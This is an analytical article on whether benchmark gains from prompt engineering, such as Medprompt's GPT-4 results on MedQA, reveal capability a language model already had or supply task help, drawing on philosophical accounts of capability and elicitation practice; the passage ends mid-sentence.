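# Do large benchmark gains from prompt engineering reveal capability a language model already had?

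## Prompts, frozen models and two readings of a higher score

Prompt engineering is the practice of changing the text given to a language model, but not the model itself, to get better answers. The gains can be large, and the best-known example comes from medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. With five solved questions in front of each test question, GPT-4 got 81.4% right. With a more elaborate prompting strategy called Medprompt, the same unaltered model got 90.2%. The gain of 8.8 percentage points, or about 112 questions, took GPT-4 past Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had trained specially for medical questions.

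Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 already had the extra medical ability and the simpler prompt left part of it unused, or whether the strategy supplied something GPT-4 lacked. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen current models the same prompt and recorded scores between 67.5% and 94.7% on the questions GPT-4 had answered, so the best models now pass GPT-4's record without a prompt tailored to them. The same problem of interpretation applies to newer models, because someone still has to choose the prompt behind every published score.

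### What goes into a prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the many numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the question. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Microsoft study, used a short template. It has a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question, the lettered options, and the word "Answer" with an opening bracket, after which the model fills in a letter. One question describes a 40-year-old woman with too much calcium in her blood and a recent kidney stone, and asks how parathyroid hormone raises calcium. GPT-4 correctly answered F, increased production of the active form of vitamin D.

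A frozen model's weights stay unchanged while its prompts vary. Fine-tuning, the alternative, changes the weights through further training, usually on data from one task or field. Med-PaLM 2 had been fine-tuned on medical questions, whereas GPT-4 was frozen throughout the comparison. Because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, its effect ends with the answer, and whatever it contributed has to be supplied again for the next question.

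MedQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that lets researchers compare models by score. To measure how much a prompt raises a score, they need a simple baseline prompt for comparison. In the earlier study, Nori and colleagues made theirs as plain as they could because they wanted to know how GPT-4 performed without special prompting. Their software restricted the reply to a single answer letter, so the model could not write out its working.

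A prompting strategy is a procedure for turning each test question into a prompt, and most strategies use the same few techniques. Few-shot examples are solved examples placed before the question, such as five other exam questions with their correct letters. A prompt without any is called zero-shot. A chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer, as in "High calcium and a stone suggest an overactive parathyroid gland, whose hormone raises active vitamin D, so F." Ensembling means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, so runs ending in F, F, B, F and C give F. Medprompt uses all three techniques.

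Held-out questions are test questions that nobody used to design or choose the prompt. A researcher who tries forty wordings on 1,000 questions, for example, can check the winning prompt on 200 others. Nori and colleagues describe an extreme case of a prompt fitted too closely to particular questions. It contains a lookup table of the benchmark's own questions, so it would do very well on those and much less well on new ones. They compare the choice of a prompting strategy to a setting of the whole test, which an experimenter can also tune too closely to the questions, and they held out a fifth of each benchmark to guard against this.

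### The two readings

On the revealed-capability reading, a better prompt shows a skill that the frozen model already had. Training put the knowledge into the weights, and the better prompt brought out more of it than the baseline prompt did. Nori and colleagues take this view of their own result and conclude that GPT-4 possesses "deep specialist capabilities". *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) generalizes the view, arguing that prompting is a kind of behavioural science and that researchers discovered most of what language models can do by trying prompts, well before anyone could explain the results from the weights.

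Good evidence for this reading requires a prompt that adds almost no information to the question. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a prompt close to this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. When they added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith benchmark, a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same sentence also raised scores on puzzles about dates, coin flips and shuffled objects. It contains no arithmetic and no information about any of these tasks, so the model must have supplied the arithmetic.

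On the task-engineering reading, the prompting procedure supplied part of what solves the task, which may have been worked examples, facts, a method, or more computation per question. The higher score is then a result for the frozen model and the procedure together. Even the Medprompt paper gives this reading some support, noting that examples in a prompt can have effects similar to those of fine-tuning.

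The clearest case here comes from toy planning problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, gave GPT-4 261 problems in which every block starts on a table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order. GPT-4 solved 3.8% zero-shot and 5.0% with the prompt "Let's think step by step". It solved 59.3% when the prompt contained worked examples of exactly this kind of stacking, with each step annotated by hand. Accuracy then fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, which is hard to explain if the prompt had only brought out a general stacking skill. Stechly and colleagues conclude that such gains depend on human labour and on prompts that fit a narrow class of problems. Their results are slightly more favourable to the model than that, because GPT-4 still solved 51.3% with a broader procedure that in principle solves any problem in this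 block world. But people wrote that procedure too, and GPT-4 solved very few of the problems without it.

The arithmetic and blocks examples suggest two tests for other cases. If a prompt reveals a skill, then prompts with little task content should work, and the gain should carry over to new questions of the same kind. If a prompt supplies the solution, the gain should grow with the amount of task-specific material in it and shrink as questions move away from that material. Neither test fully separates the two readings. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, but it makes the model write out intermediate results, and Kojima's procedure then used a second prompt to extract the answer from them. A defender of the task-engineering reading can count that extra writing as computation the procedure added, while a defender of the other reading will reply that the model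 did the writing. They agree on the facts but define capability differently, so they disagree about what should count as the model's own.

Both readings can also be partly true of the same gain. MedCalc-Bench is a benchmark of 1,100 questions, each of which describes a patient and asks for a standard clinical score, such as an estimate of kidney function. The model has to find the right values in the description, recall the formula and calculate the score. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the formula to the prompt, and the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run Python code under both prompts. Extra instructions to work step by step added only another half point. The prompt supplied only the formula, so the ability to find the values and apply the formula to them came from the model. It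 makes little sense to divide the 29.6 points between the formula and that ability, because neither would have produced the gain without the other.

### Why it matters which reading is right

A low score may mean that a model cannot do a task, or only that the prompt was bad. Rewriting a prompt takes far less work than training the model further, giving it a tool or replacing it. Mistaking a bad prompt for inability is most serious when the task is dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack, because the low score falsely reassures people. Safety testers therefore practise elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that testers who skip this step may significantly underestimate what a model, or a malicious person using it, could achieve. It cites research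 in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, though elicitation in this sense includes outside tools and teams of models as well as prompts. The institute defines it as an effort to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, which covers both revealing an ability and adding to it. This broad definition is reasonable for safety testing because an attacker can also add examples and computation.

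According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to test models with state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize underestimation of their capabilities. The Code lists prompt engineering as an example of such methods.

Outside safety work, the same confusion produces misleading headlines. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They describe a hypothetical study of a small model, tested zero-shot with no reasoning and no tools, that newspapers report as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". In their view, a claim about a model's capability that leaves out how the testers asked is a claim about one test configuration. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was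 switched on.

The opposite error is to credit a model with something the prompt provided. GLM-4.6V scored 81.5% on clinical calculations with the formulas in its prompt, so a hospital that uses it without them should expect a score nearer 52%.

### How the baseline sets the size of a gain

A gain is a difference between two scores:

gain = score with the new prompt − score with the baseline prompt

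Anything that lowers the baseline score therefore enlarges the gain, however good or bad the new prompt is. In an invented example, a frozen model answers 100 exam questions with the baseline prompt "Answer the question" and scores 60. In 15 of the other 40 replies, it describes the correct option without giving its letter, so the scoring program marks them wrong. Adding the sentence "Reply with a single letter" raises the score to 75. An elaborate strategy with examples and voting raises it to 80, a gain of 20 points over the original prompt but only 5 over the repaired one. Fifteen of the 20 points reflect knowledge the model already had. The revealed-capability reading is right about those points, though in a rather trivial way, and the two readings differ only on the other 5.

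In real results, too, the size of a gain depends on the baseline. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* reports that GPT-4 scored 81.7% on MedQA with no examples and 83.9% with randomly chosen ones, so the final score of 90.2% is a gain of either 8.5 or 6.3 points. In Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the famous 61-point gain is measured from a zero-shot baseline. Two solved examples, with answers but no reasoning, already raised the model's score to 33.7%. Measured from there, the gain is 45 points, which is still very large but about a quarter smaller than the headline figure.

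Prompt engineering may add little when the baseline is already decent. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tests prompts that detect psychological themes in text, scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best technique raised F1 by an average of 0.17 when it started from an ineffective prompt. Once an effective prompt was in place, the most useful further technique added 0.03. Although these gains came from different techniques and are only loosely comparable, the second is much smaller.

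Small gains can also be due to luck, since the best of many prompts will beat the baseline by chance alone. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments. The best prompt gained 1.9 points on whichever group of comments scored lowest. The best of 36 equally good prompts would have gained an average of 2.7 points by chance.

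In the most thorough study of baselines, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of written reasoning against two kinds of direct answer. In one, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, the experimenters began the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later, so that it had no room to reason. On competition mathematics, chain of thought raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over the requested answer and 16.0 over the forced answer. The first gain was small because the model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. Those replies usually contained reasoning, so the baseline already included most of the benefit of chain of thought.

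The 2.7 points measure what the instruction to reason adds for someone who would otherwise just ask for an answer. The 16.0 points come closer to measuring what the written reasoning itself contributes, though cutting a reply short can affect a model in other ways. Depending on which figure they see, readers could conclude that prompting hardly matters for this model or that it matters a good deal. Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs drawn from 29 smaller models.

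This choice can even determine whether a prompt appears to help or hurt. On grade-school arithmetic, adding five examples that gave only answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average when the models were free to write out their working, and raised it by 2.9 points when they were not. The models that were free to write followed the examples and gave only answers, so they lost the benefit of their working. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the baseline. The problem is growing, because the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and users cannot switch reasoning off.

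## What it means for a model to have a capability before the prompt is found

Whether GPT-4 had its extra medical ability all along depends on what it means for a model to have an ability it has not yet shown. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human abilities to develop a detailed answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their running example is a fictional man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

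### Queries, success and background conditions

To test Kevin, someone has to choose vases and decide what counts as a correct verdict. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, each vase is a query, and the rule for judging Kevin's verdict is the success condition. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and a model succeeds if it outputs 57.

The tester also has to set the background conditions, such as the lighting and how long Kevin may look at each vase. For a language model, these include the prompting strategy, which might turn the pair of numbers into "What is 23 + 34?" or some other input. They also include the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and the rule for picking each next unit from the model's scores.

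Harding and Sharadin define a model as the function determined by its weights and architecture. That function takes a list of text units and scores every possible next unit. By this definition, nearly everything in Medprompt, including its examples and voting, is outside the model.

### Three requirements for any definition

A definition of capability should require reliability, because a single right answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It will eventually answer a medical exam question correctly, but nobody would call it a medical expert. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, counts a question as within a model's capability only if the probability of a correct answer exceeds a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

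The definition should also separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability is exercised on a particular occasion. Cognitive scientists take this distinction from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. A person with an eye for vases, for example, still has it when the light is bad. Harding and Sharadin treat the gains from few-shot examples and chain of thought as changes in performance, writing that these methods change how the ability is elicited but not the ability itself. This is the revealed-capability reading, which they offer as an intuition, without evidence from particular tasks.

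Finally, a success should not count if it is a coincidence. Kevin might score perfectly because he has memorized these vases, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models do both. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that an early model, BERT, owed much of its high score on a logic benchmark to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They also cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 had memorized most of a standard dataset about cause and effect. Both models succeeded reliably, so reliable success is not enough to show that a model has a capability.

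### From "some prompt works" to the conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with a simple definition, which they call orthodox:

A model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds at it under some set of background conditions.

Under this definition, a model has the ability before anyone finds the prompt, because the same prompt would have worked earlier. The definition also means that a thousand failed prompts cannot rule out an ability that one successful prompt could establish. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input.

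The orthodox definition doesn't specify where the success comes from. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an earlier definition that does. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model can be made to do it through prompt engineering, light fine-tuning or a similar technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". But applying this definition requires already knowing whether a technique harnesses a capability or adds one, which is what the definition was supposed to help us decide.

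Harding and Sharadin add a condition instead. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was aimed at the task, then the output is correct. They call such an output a case of the model "trying", but they mean nothing about will or intention. They test for it by changing the input in two ways:

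- The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task.
- The output should stay the same when the tester changes something that does not matter to the task.

Suppose that someone types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57, which is correct. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that was adding would output 58, but this one will output 57 again because it is repeating a number from the prompt. It fails the first half of the test, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to output 57, it will probably fail the second half. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should make no difference to the sum, but a random answer will probably change.

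To evaluate a model, a tester would run many queries under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this method has limits. In translation, almost any change of wording matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

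### When the strategy solves the question

Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. Most real strategies are templates, but under this definition a strategy for addition problems could compute the sum itself and write it into the prompt. The pair 23 and 34 would become "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", and every other pair would get its own correct sum. Any model that follows simple instructions would then succeed on every query. By the orthodox definition that model can add, and by the same reasoning it can do anything the strategy's writer can do.

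The behavioural test catches this only if the tester changes the numbers after the strategy has run. If the tester changes 23 to 24 before then, the strategy computes the new sum and writes "output 58", and the model outputs 58, as an adder would. Rewording the question doesn't change the output, so the model passes both halves of the test and counts as able to add. If the tester instead changes 23 to 24 in the finished input, the instruction still contains 57, so the model outputs 57 and fails.

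The definition allows either procedure, since it refers to changes to the input but explains the relevant ones as changes to the query. The better interpretation of their account is that the tester alters the finished text, as in their worked example. They also claim that the test excludes "gerrymandered" conditions, in which a model succeeds by repeating information from its prompt, and this is true only under that interpretation.

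Holding the rest of the prompt fixed causes problems for strategies that call the model more than once. In Kojima and colleagues' procedure, the second prompt contained the reasoning that GPT-3 had just written. If a tester changes a number only in the second prompt, the old reasoning remains and the model will probably copy its result. The model would then fail the test even though it had done all the arithmetic. A fairer rule would hold fixed whatever came from outside the model and let the model rewrite whatever it wrote itself. The calculator strategy fails under this rule, and Kojima's procedure can pass. The rule is an addition to Harding and Sharadin's account, but it serves their purpose.

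Prompts that supply part of the solution are harder to deal with. GLM-4.6V, for example, did much better on clinical calculations with the formula in its prompt. If a tester changes the patient's age in the finished prompt, a model that is using the formula will change its answer accordingly, and it will ignore a mere rewording. It passes the test, and if its score with the formula counts as reliable, then by this standard it can do clinical calculations. Its dependence on the formula shows up only if the tester asks for a different clinical score and leaves the old formula in place. So the test works well on prompts that contain the answer but badly on prompts that contain part of the solution, which are the subject of most disputes about prompt engineering.

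A graded measure would help here, and Harding and Sharadin suggest one for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces a new model, but if a skill appears after very little of it, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model had the skill. They propose using the amount of training needed to measure how hard the skill was to elicit. For prompts, the equivalent would be the amount of task-specific help a model needs before it succeeds.

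### When the strategy becomes a new model

Harding and Sharadin also suggest a way to avoid crediting the model with what outside help contributes. They regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention and propose that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations belongs to the model. When the surrounding machinery becomes especially complex, for example by chaining many calls to a language model, they think it appropriate to treat the whole system as a new model.

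This concession brings them close to the task-engineering reading. If GPT-4 with Medprompt is a new model, then the record score belongs to that model and does not establish what GPT-4 could do. Harding and Sharadin do not say how complex a strategy has to be, so Medprompt might or might not make GPT-4 a new model. They also say that changes to the sampling procedure affect performance but not capability, and Medprompt's vote over several samples is arguably such a change.

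A strategy's complexity is also a poor guide to how much it contributes, and the source of the help matters more. The calculator strategy is one line long, yet the calculator does all the computation. Asking the model the same question a hundred times and counting the answers is far more elaborate, but that strategy contains no knowledge of the subject.

### Rival accounts of capability

The best philosophical case that prompts reveal existing capabilities comes from Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and they argue that researchers are quick to doubt a model's successes but rarely doubt its failures. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled the grammar of sentences with nested clauses better than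 language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave models some preparation too, by putting a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

In another of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, the prompt does not change. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses. Given a sentence about glow sticks that did not fit into jars, the model favoured the wrong word after a few repetitions and the right one after more. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model already had the competence, but too little computation had hidden it. They say the same about chain of thought.

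"Ideal conditions" could include a prompt full of solutions, which is also the weakness of the orthodox definition. But Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Knowing that the reply should be a single letter is independent of knowing medicine, so a prompt that states the format only removes an auxiliary obstacle. A prompt that supplies the formula for kidney function does more than that by their criterion, because knowing the formula is not independent of being able to estimate kidney function from a patient's record.

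Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to these models. There is good evidence for it in people, who find sentences steadily harder with each added level of nesting, as expected if they know the grammar but run short of memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that nothing comparable holds for current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they treat such sentences. This objection is fair for grammar but does not carry over to arithmetic, where GPT-3 did much better when it had room to write out its working. Researchers therefore have to establish the distinction task by task.

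A different view is that capability is an average and not a maximum. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under a stated theory of what capability is. They adapt a model from educational testing:

score on a question = capability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

In tests of people, examiners can treat everything that affects a score other than capability as noise. In tests of language models, phrasing and context shift the score systematically. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the effect of phrasing averages out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, and they estimate capability from many phrasings. Suppose that five natural wordings give scores of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 78. The estimate of capability is the mean, 66, and the 12 extra points from the best wording are an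 effect of phrasing. By the orthodox definition, however, the model was already capable of scoring 78 before anyone found that wording.

The average better predicts what an ordinary user will get, while the maximum is more useful to someone worried about what a determined user could get. The average is hard to estimate because, as Jo and Wilson admit, nobody knows the true distribution of natural phrasings. Their experiments also held reasoning and repeated sampling constant, and it is hard to say what the natural distribution of strategies like Medprompt would be. Jo and Wilson argue that researchers should say which theory they are using, without claiming that any one theory is correct.

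Another definition treats capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures capability against the demands of each question. On this view, putting the formula in the prompt lowers the question's demand for knowledge without changing the model's capability. This view also explains why a gain that reveals a general skill should carry over to other tasks with similar demands.

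The most cautious option is to define capability as whatever a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does. Under this definition, GPT-4 with five examples and GPT-4 with Medprompt have two different results, and there is no further fact to argue about. The definition is clear and makes capability easy to measure, but safety testers who use it can't say that a weak prompt made them underestimate a model.

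### Abilities that models have and do not use

Recent experiments try to show the gap between having an ability and using it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) examined 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models and found no problems solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. When he asked the models directly for such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. The study is small, and Shigemura judged all the outputs himself. One of the direct requests also mentioned supernatural intervention and unexplained coincidence, so it supplied part of the answer. The models can plainly give examples of miracles, but listing them on request is a different and easier task than working one into a story.

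*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) is a better example because it measures trying and succeeding separately. When users' requests were vague, the models it tested asked for clarification at most 11% of the time, whatever their size. A prompt made a model ask more often, which suggests that it could ask all along. But its questions were no more efficient at getting the missing information, and only further training greatly improved that efficiency.

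Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to the two most common techniques. They suggest that few-shot examples mainly get a model to try the right task, while chain of thought doesn't change what the model tries to do but makes it more likely to succeed. This division is useful but too simple, since the worked examples in the stacking problems gave GPT-4 a method as well as a task.

### Five things a prompting procedure can supply

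Whether a gain reveals a capability the model already had depends largely on what the procedure supplied. A procedure can supply five main things, and many strategies combine several of them.

1. Clarity about the task and format. A model has to work out from the prompt what the user wants, and *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) shows that when a prompt carries too little information about the task, some error remains however capable the model is. An instruction such as "Reply with a single letter" supplies no medicine or arithmetic. Gains from clarity favour the revealed-capability reading.

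2. Extra computation. This includes chain of thought and ensembling. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, argues that more reasoning or search only brings out decisions that a system's information and tools already support. Voting illustrates this well. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, a majority of five independent votes is right about 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to about 32%. Voting amplifies a preference that the model already has, even if the preference is wrong. These gains favour the revealed-capability reading, provided that the claim includes the cost: the model can do the task with this much computation. Someone who defines capability by a single direct answer will count them as task engineering.

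3. Labelled examples. A few examples may only show what kind of answer to give, as with the nested sentences, and then they favour the revealed-capability reading. They may also teach a method, as with the stacking problems, and then they favour the task-engineering reading. Varying the examples can help to tell these cases apart: if almost any will do, they are probably only clarifying the task.

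4. Task knowledge written by a person or another model. Formulas, procedures and hints belong here, and at the extreme so does the finished answer. They favour the task-engineering reading, although the model still has to apply them. Retrieved text can be a borderline case. Liu distinguishes retrieval that only filters what a system could already access from retrieval that brings in something new, and only the latter changes what the system is able to decide. If the model being tested wrote the hints itself, without help, they count as extra computation.

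5. Selection against scored examples. A prompt optimizer tries many prompts on questions with known answers and keeps the best, so the answers influence the prompt even if none of them appears in it. Choosing one of 36 ready-made prompts can convey only about five bits of information (log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2), which is far too little to teach a model medicine. If the winner contains no task knowledge and still does much better on held-out questions, the gain favours the revealed-capability reading. If the gain disappears on held-out questions, it was luck and supports neither reading. But many optimizers use a meta-model that reads the failed answers and writes new instructions. That can put task knowledge into the prompt, and the resulting gain then favours the task-engineering reading.

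## Medprompt: how prompting took GPT-4 past a medical specialist model

At the start of 2023, the usual way to make a language model good at medicine was to train it on medical material. Small models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT did well because they were trained on biomedical text, and Google was fine-tuning much larger models on medical questions. Its Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, above the pass mark of about 60%. Med-PaLM 2, announced on 14 March 2023, reached 86.5%. Eight months later, the Medprompt team at Microsoft set out to beat that record with GPT-4 and better prompts.

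### Med-PaLM 2 and its 44 calls per question

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) built the specialist model by fine-tuning PaLM 2, Google's general-purpose model of the time, on five medical datasets, as they describe in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Almost all the examples were exam questions, with 10,178 from MedQA's training set and 182,822 from MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Another 64 examples showed how to answer the public's health questions at length, and the team weighted these so heavily that they made up a quarter of the training mixture.

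For exam questions, Google also used an elaborate prompting strategy, called ensemble refinement, on the finished model. The model first answers the question eleven times, writing out its reasoning each time, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. It then receives the question again with all eleven attempts and writes an improved answer. It repeats this second step 33 times, for a total of 44 calls to the model per question, and the most common of the 33 answers becomes the final answer.

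With five solved examples and no written reasoning, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. Having the model write out its reasoning and taking a vote over eleven attempts raised the score to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. Prompting therefore added 5.7 points to the specialist model's score. The record score of 86.5% came from a separate version that the team had fine-tuned only on MedQA.

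### GPT-4 with plain prompts

On 20 March 2023, six days after Google's announcement, Nori and colleagues published their plain-prompt study of GPT-4. The model scored 78.9% on MedQA with no examples, 81.4% with five random examples, and 82.3% with five that a panel of clinicians had chosen for the first Med-PaLM. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with the same clinician-chosen examples, 2.6 points below GPT-4. Neither model wrote out its reasoning in these tests, and Med-PaLM 2 took the lead only with its more elaborate prompts. The later contest therefore compared a fine-tuned model using one elaborate strategy with a general model using another, so it was not a simple test of prompting against fine-tuning.

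In the March study, Microsoft also tested GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. With five random examples and no reasoning, GPT-4-base scored 86.1%, 0.4 points below Google's record. The knowledge needed for that score was evidently in the weights after the first phase of training. The later training either removed some of that knowledge or made it harder to reach with a plain prompt. If the knowledge only became harder to reach, part of Medprompt's gain may have come from recovering what GPT-4-base could already do. Nobody has shown this directly, and the two models have different weights, but the GPT-4-base score is the best evidence in the March study that prompting reveals capability a model already had.

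In one experiment, Nori and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step about questions from an official sample exam, then asked for the answer in a second prompt. They saw no benefit, but written reasoning was the most valuable component of Medprompt.

### How Medprompt answers a question

Nori and colleagues wanted Medprompt to be cheap to run and not to depend on medical experts. It has a preparation phase, done once for each exam, and an answering phase, repeated for each test question.

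Preparation starts with a training set, a collection of exam questions with known answers that is separate from the test. A small program called an embedding model converts each training question into a list of numbers, called a vector. Questions about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning for each training question and chooses an answer. The software stores the question, its vector, the reasoning and the answer if the answer matches the key, and otherwise discards the question on the assumption that the reasoning cannot be trusted.

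Nori and colleagues illustrate this with a question from Google's own set of worked examples. A 22-year-old marathon runner has pain on the right side of his ribs when he runs long distances, and an examination finds an exhalation dysfunction at ribs 4 and 5. Which muscle would be most useful in correcting it: anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor or quadratus lumborum? In Google's prompt, the expert explains in one sentence that only pectoralis minor arises from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's explanation is longer. It first names the internal intercostal muscle, notes that this is not among the options, and then gives pectoralis minor as the answer because that muscle arises from those ribs and can pull them down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed.

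This explanation would pass the filter because its answer is right, but its mechanism is backwards. In standard anatomy, pectoralis minor raises those ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed, which is why it can help ribs stuck in the breathed-out position. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer, and their filter cannot catch such cases. An example with an anatomical mistake can therefore end up in the prompt for another patient.

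The answering phase begins with a new question, for example an invented one about a rower with pain in the same ribs. The embedding model converts it into a vector, and the software compares this vector with every stored one by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software picks the five stored questions with the highest similarity, perhaps including the one about the runner, and puts them before the new question, with GPT-4's reasoning and answer for each. GPT-4 follows the pattern of the examples, so it writes out its reasoning about the rower before it chooses an answer.

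It does this five times, and the software shuffles the answer options each time. GPT-4 is slightly more likely to pick options in certain positions, whatever they contain, and shuffling stops this bias from favouring the same option in every run. Pectoralis minor might be option C in the first run, A in the second and D in the third. The software translates the letters back into muscles and takes the most common choice. If GPT-4 picks pectoralis minor four times and latissimus dorsi once, the final answer is pectoralis minor.

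Nori and colleagues describe one step of the preparation inconsistently. In two places they say they gave GPT-4 the training question with its correct answer, but in the algorithm itself GPT-4 has to find the answer. The algorithm is probably accurate, because the printed template contains only the question and the options, and filtering out wrong answers would achieve little if GPT-4 had already seen the correct ones. The difference matters because a model gets more help from being given the answer to explain than from having its mistakes discarded afterwards.

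Medprompt needs five calls per test question, about a ninth of the 44 that Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement needs, but it also requires one pass through the training questions beforehand. For MedQA, that means 6,365 calls for the 1,273 test questions and 10,178 for the training questions, or 16,543 in total. Ensemble refinement takes 56,012 calls on the same test, more than three times as many.

### Scores on nine medical datasets

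MultiMedQA, which Google assembled for Med-PaLM, includes nine multiple-choice datasets. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a research abstract. The six smallest sets come from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects. The table shows the number of questions in each set and the percentage of correct answers that Nori and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Questions | Med-PaLM 2 (best result) | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
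|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 144 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| College medicine | 173 | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

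Nori and colleagues write that GPT-4 with Medprompt outperformed every other model on every benchmark, which is true except for a tie with Med-PaLM 2 on professional medicine. Its lead over Med-PaLM 2 was 0.2 points on PubMedQA, equivalent to a single question, and between 2.1 and 7.1 points on the remaining seven benchmarks. The comparison favors Med-PaLM 2, because its scores are the best results from several strategies and versions of the model, whereas GPT-4 used the same strategy throughout.

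The most quoted result is the 27% cut in errors on MedQA. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 with Medprompt 9.8%:

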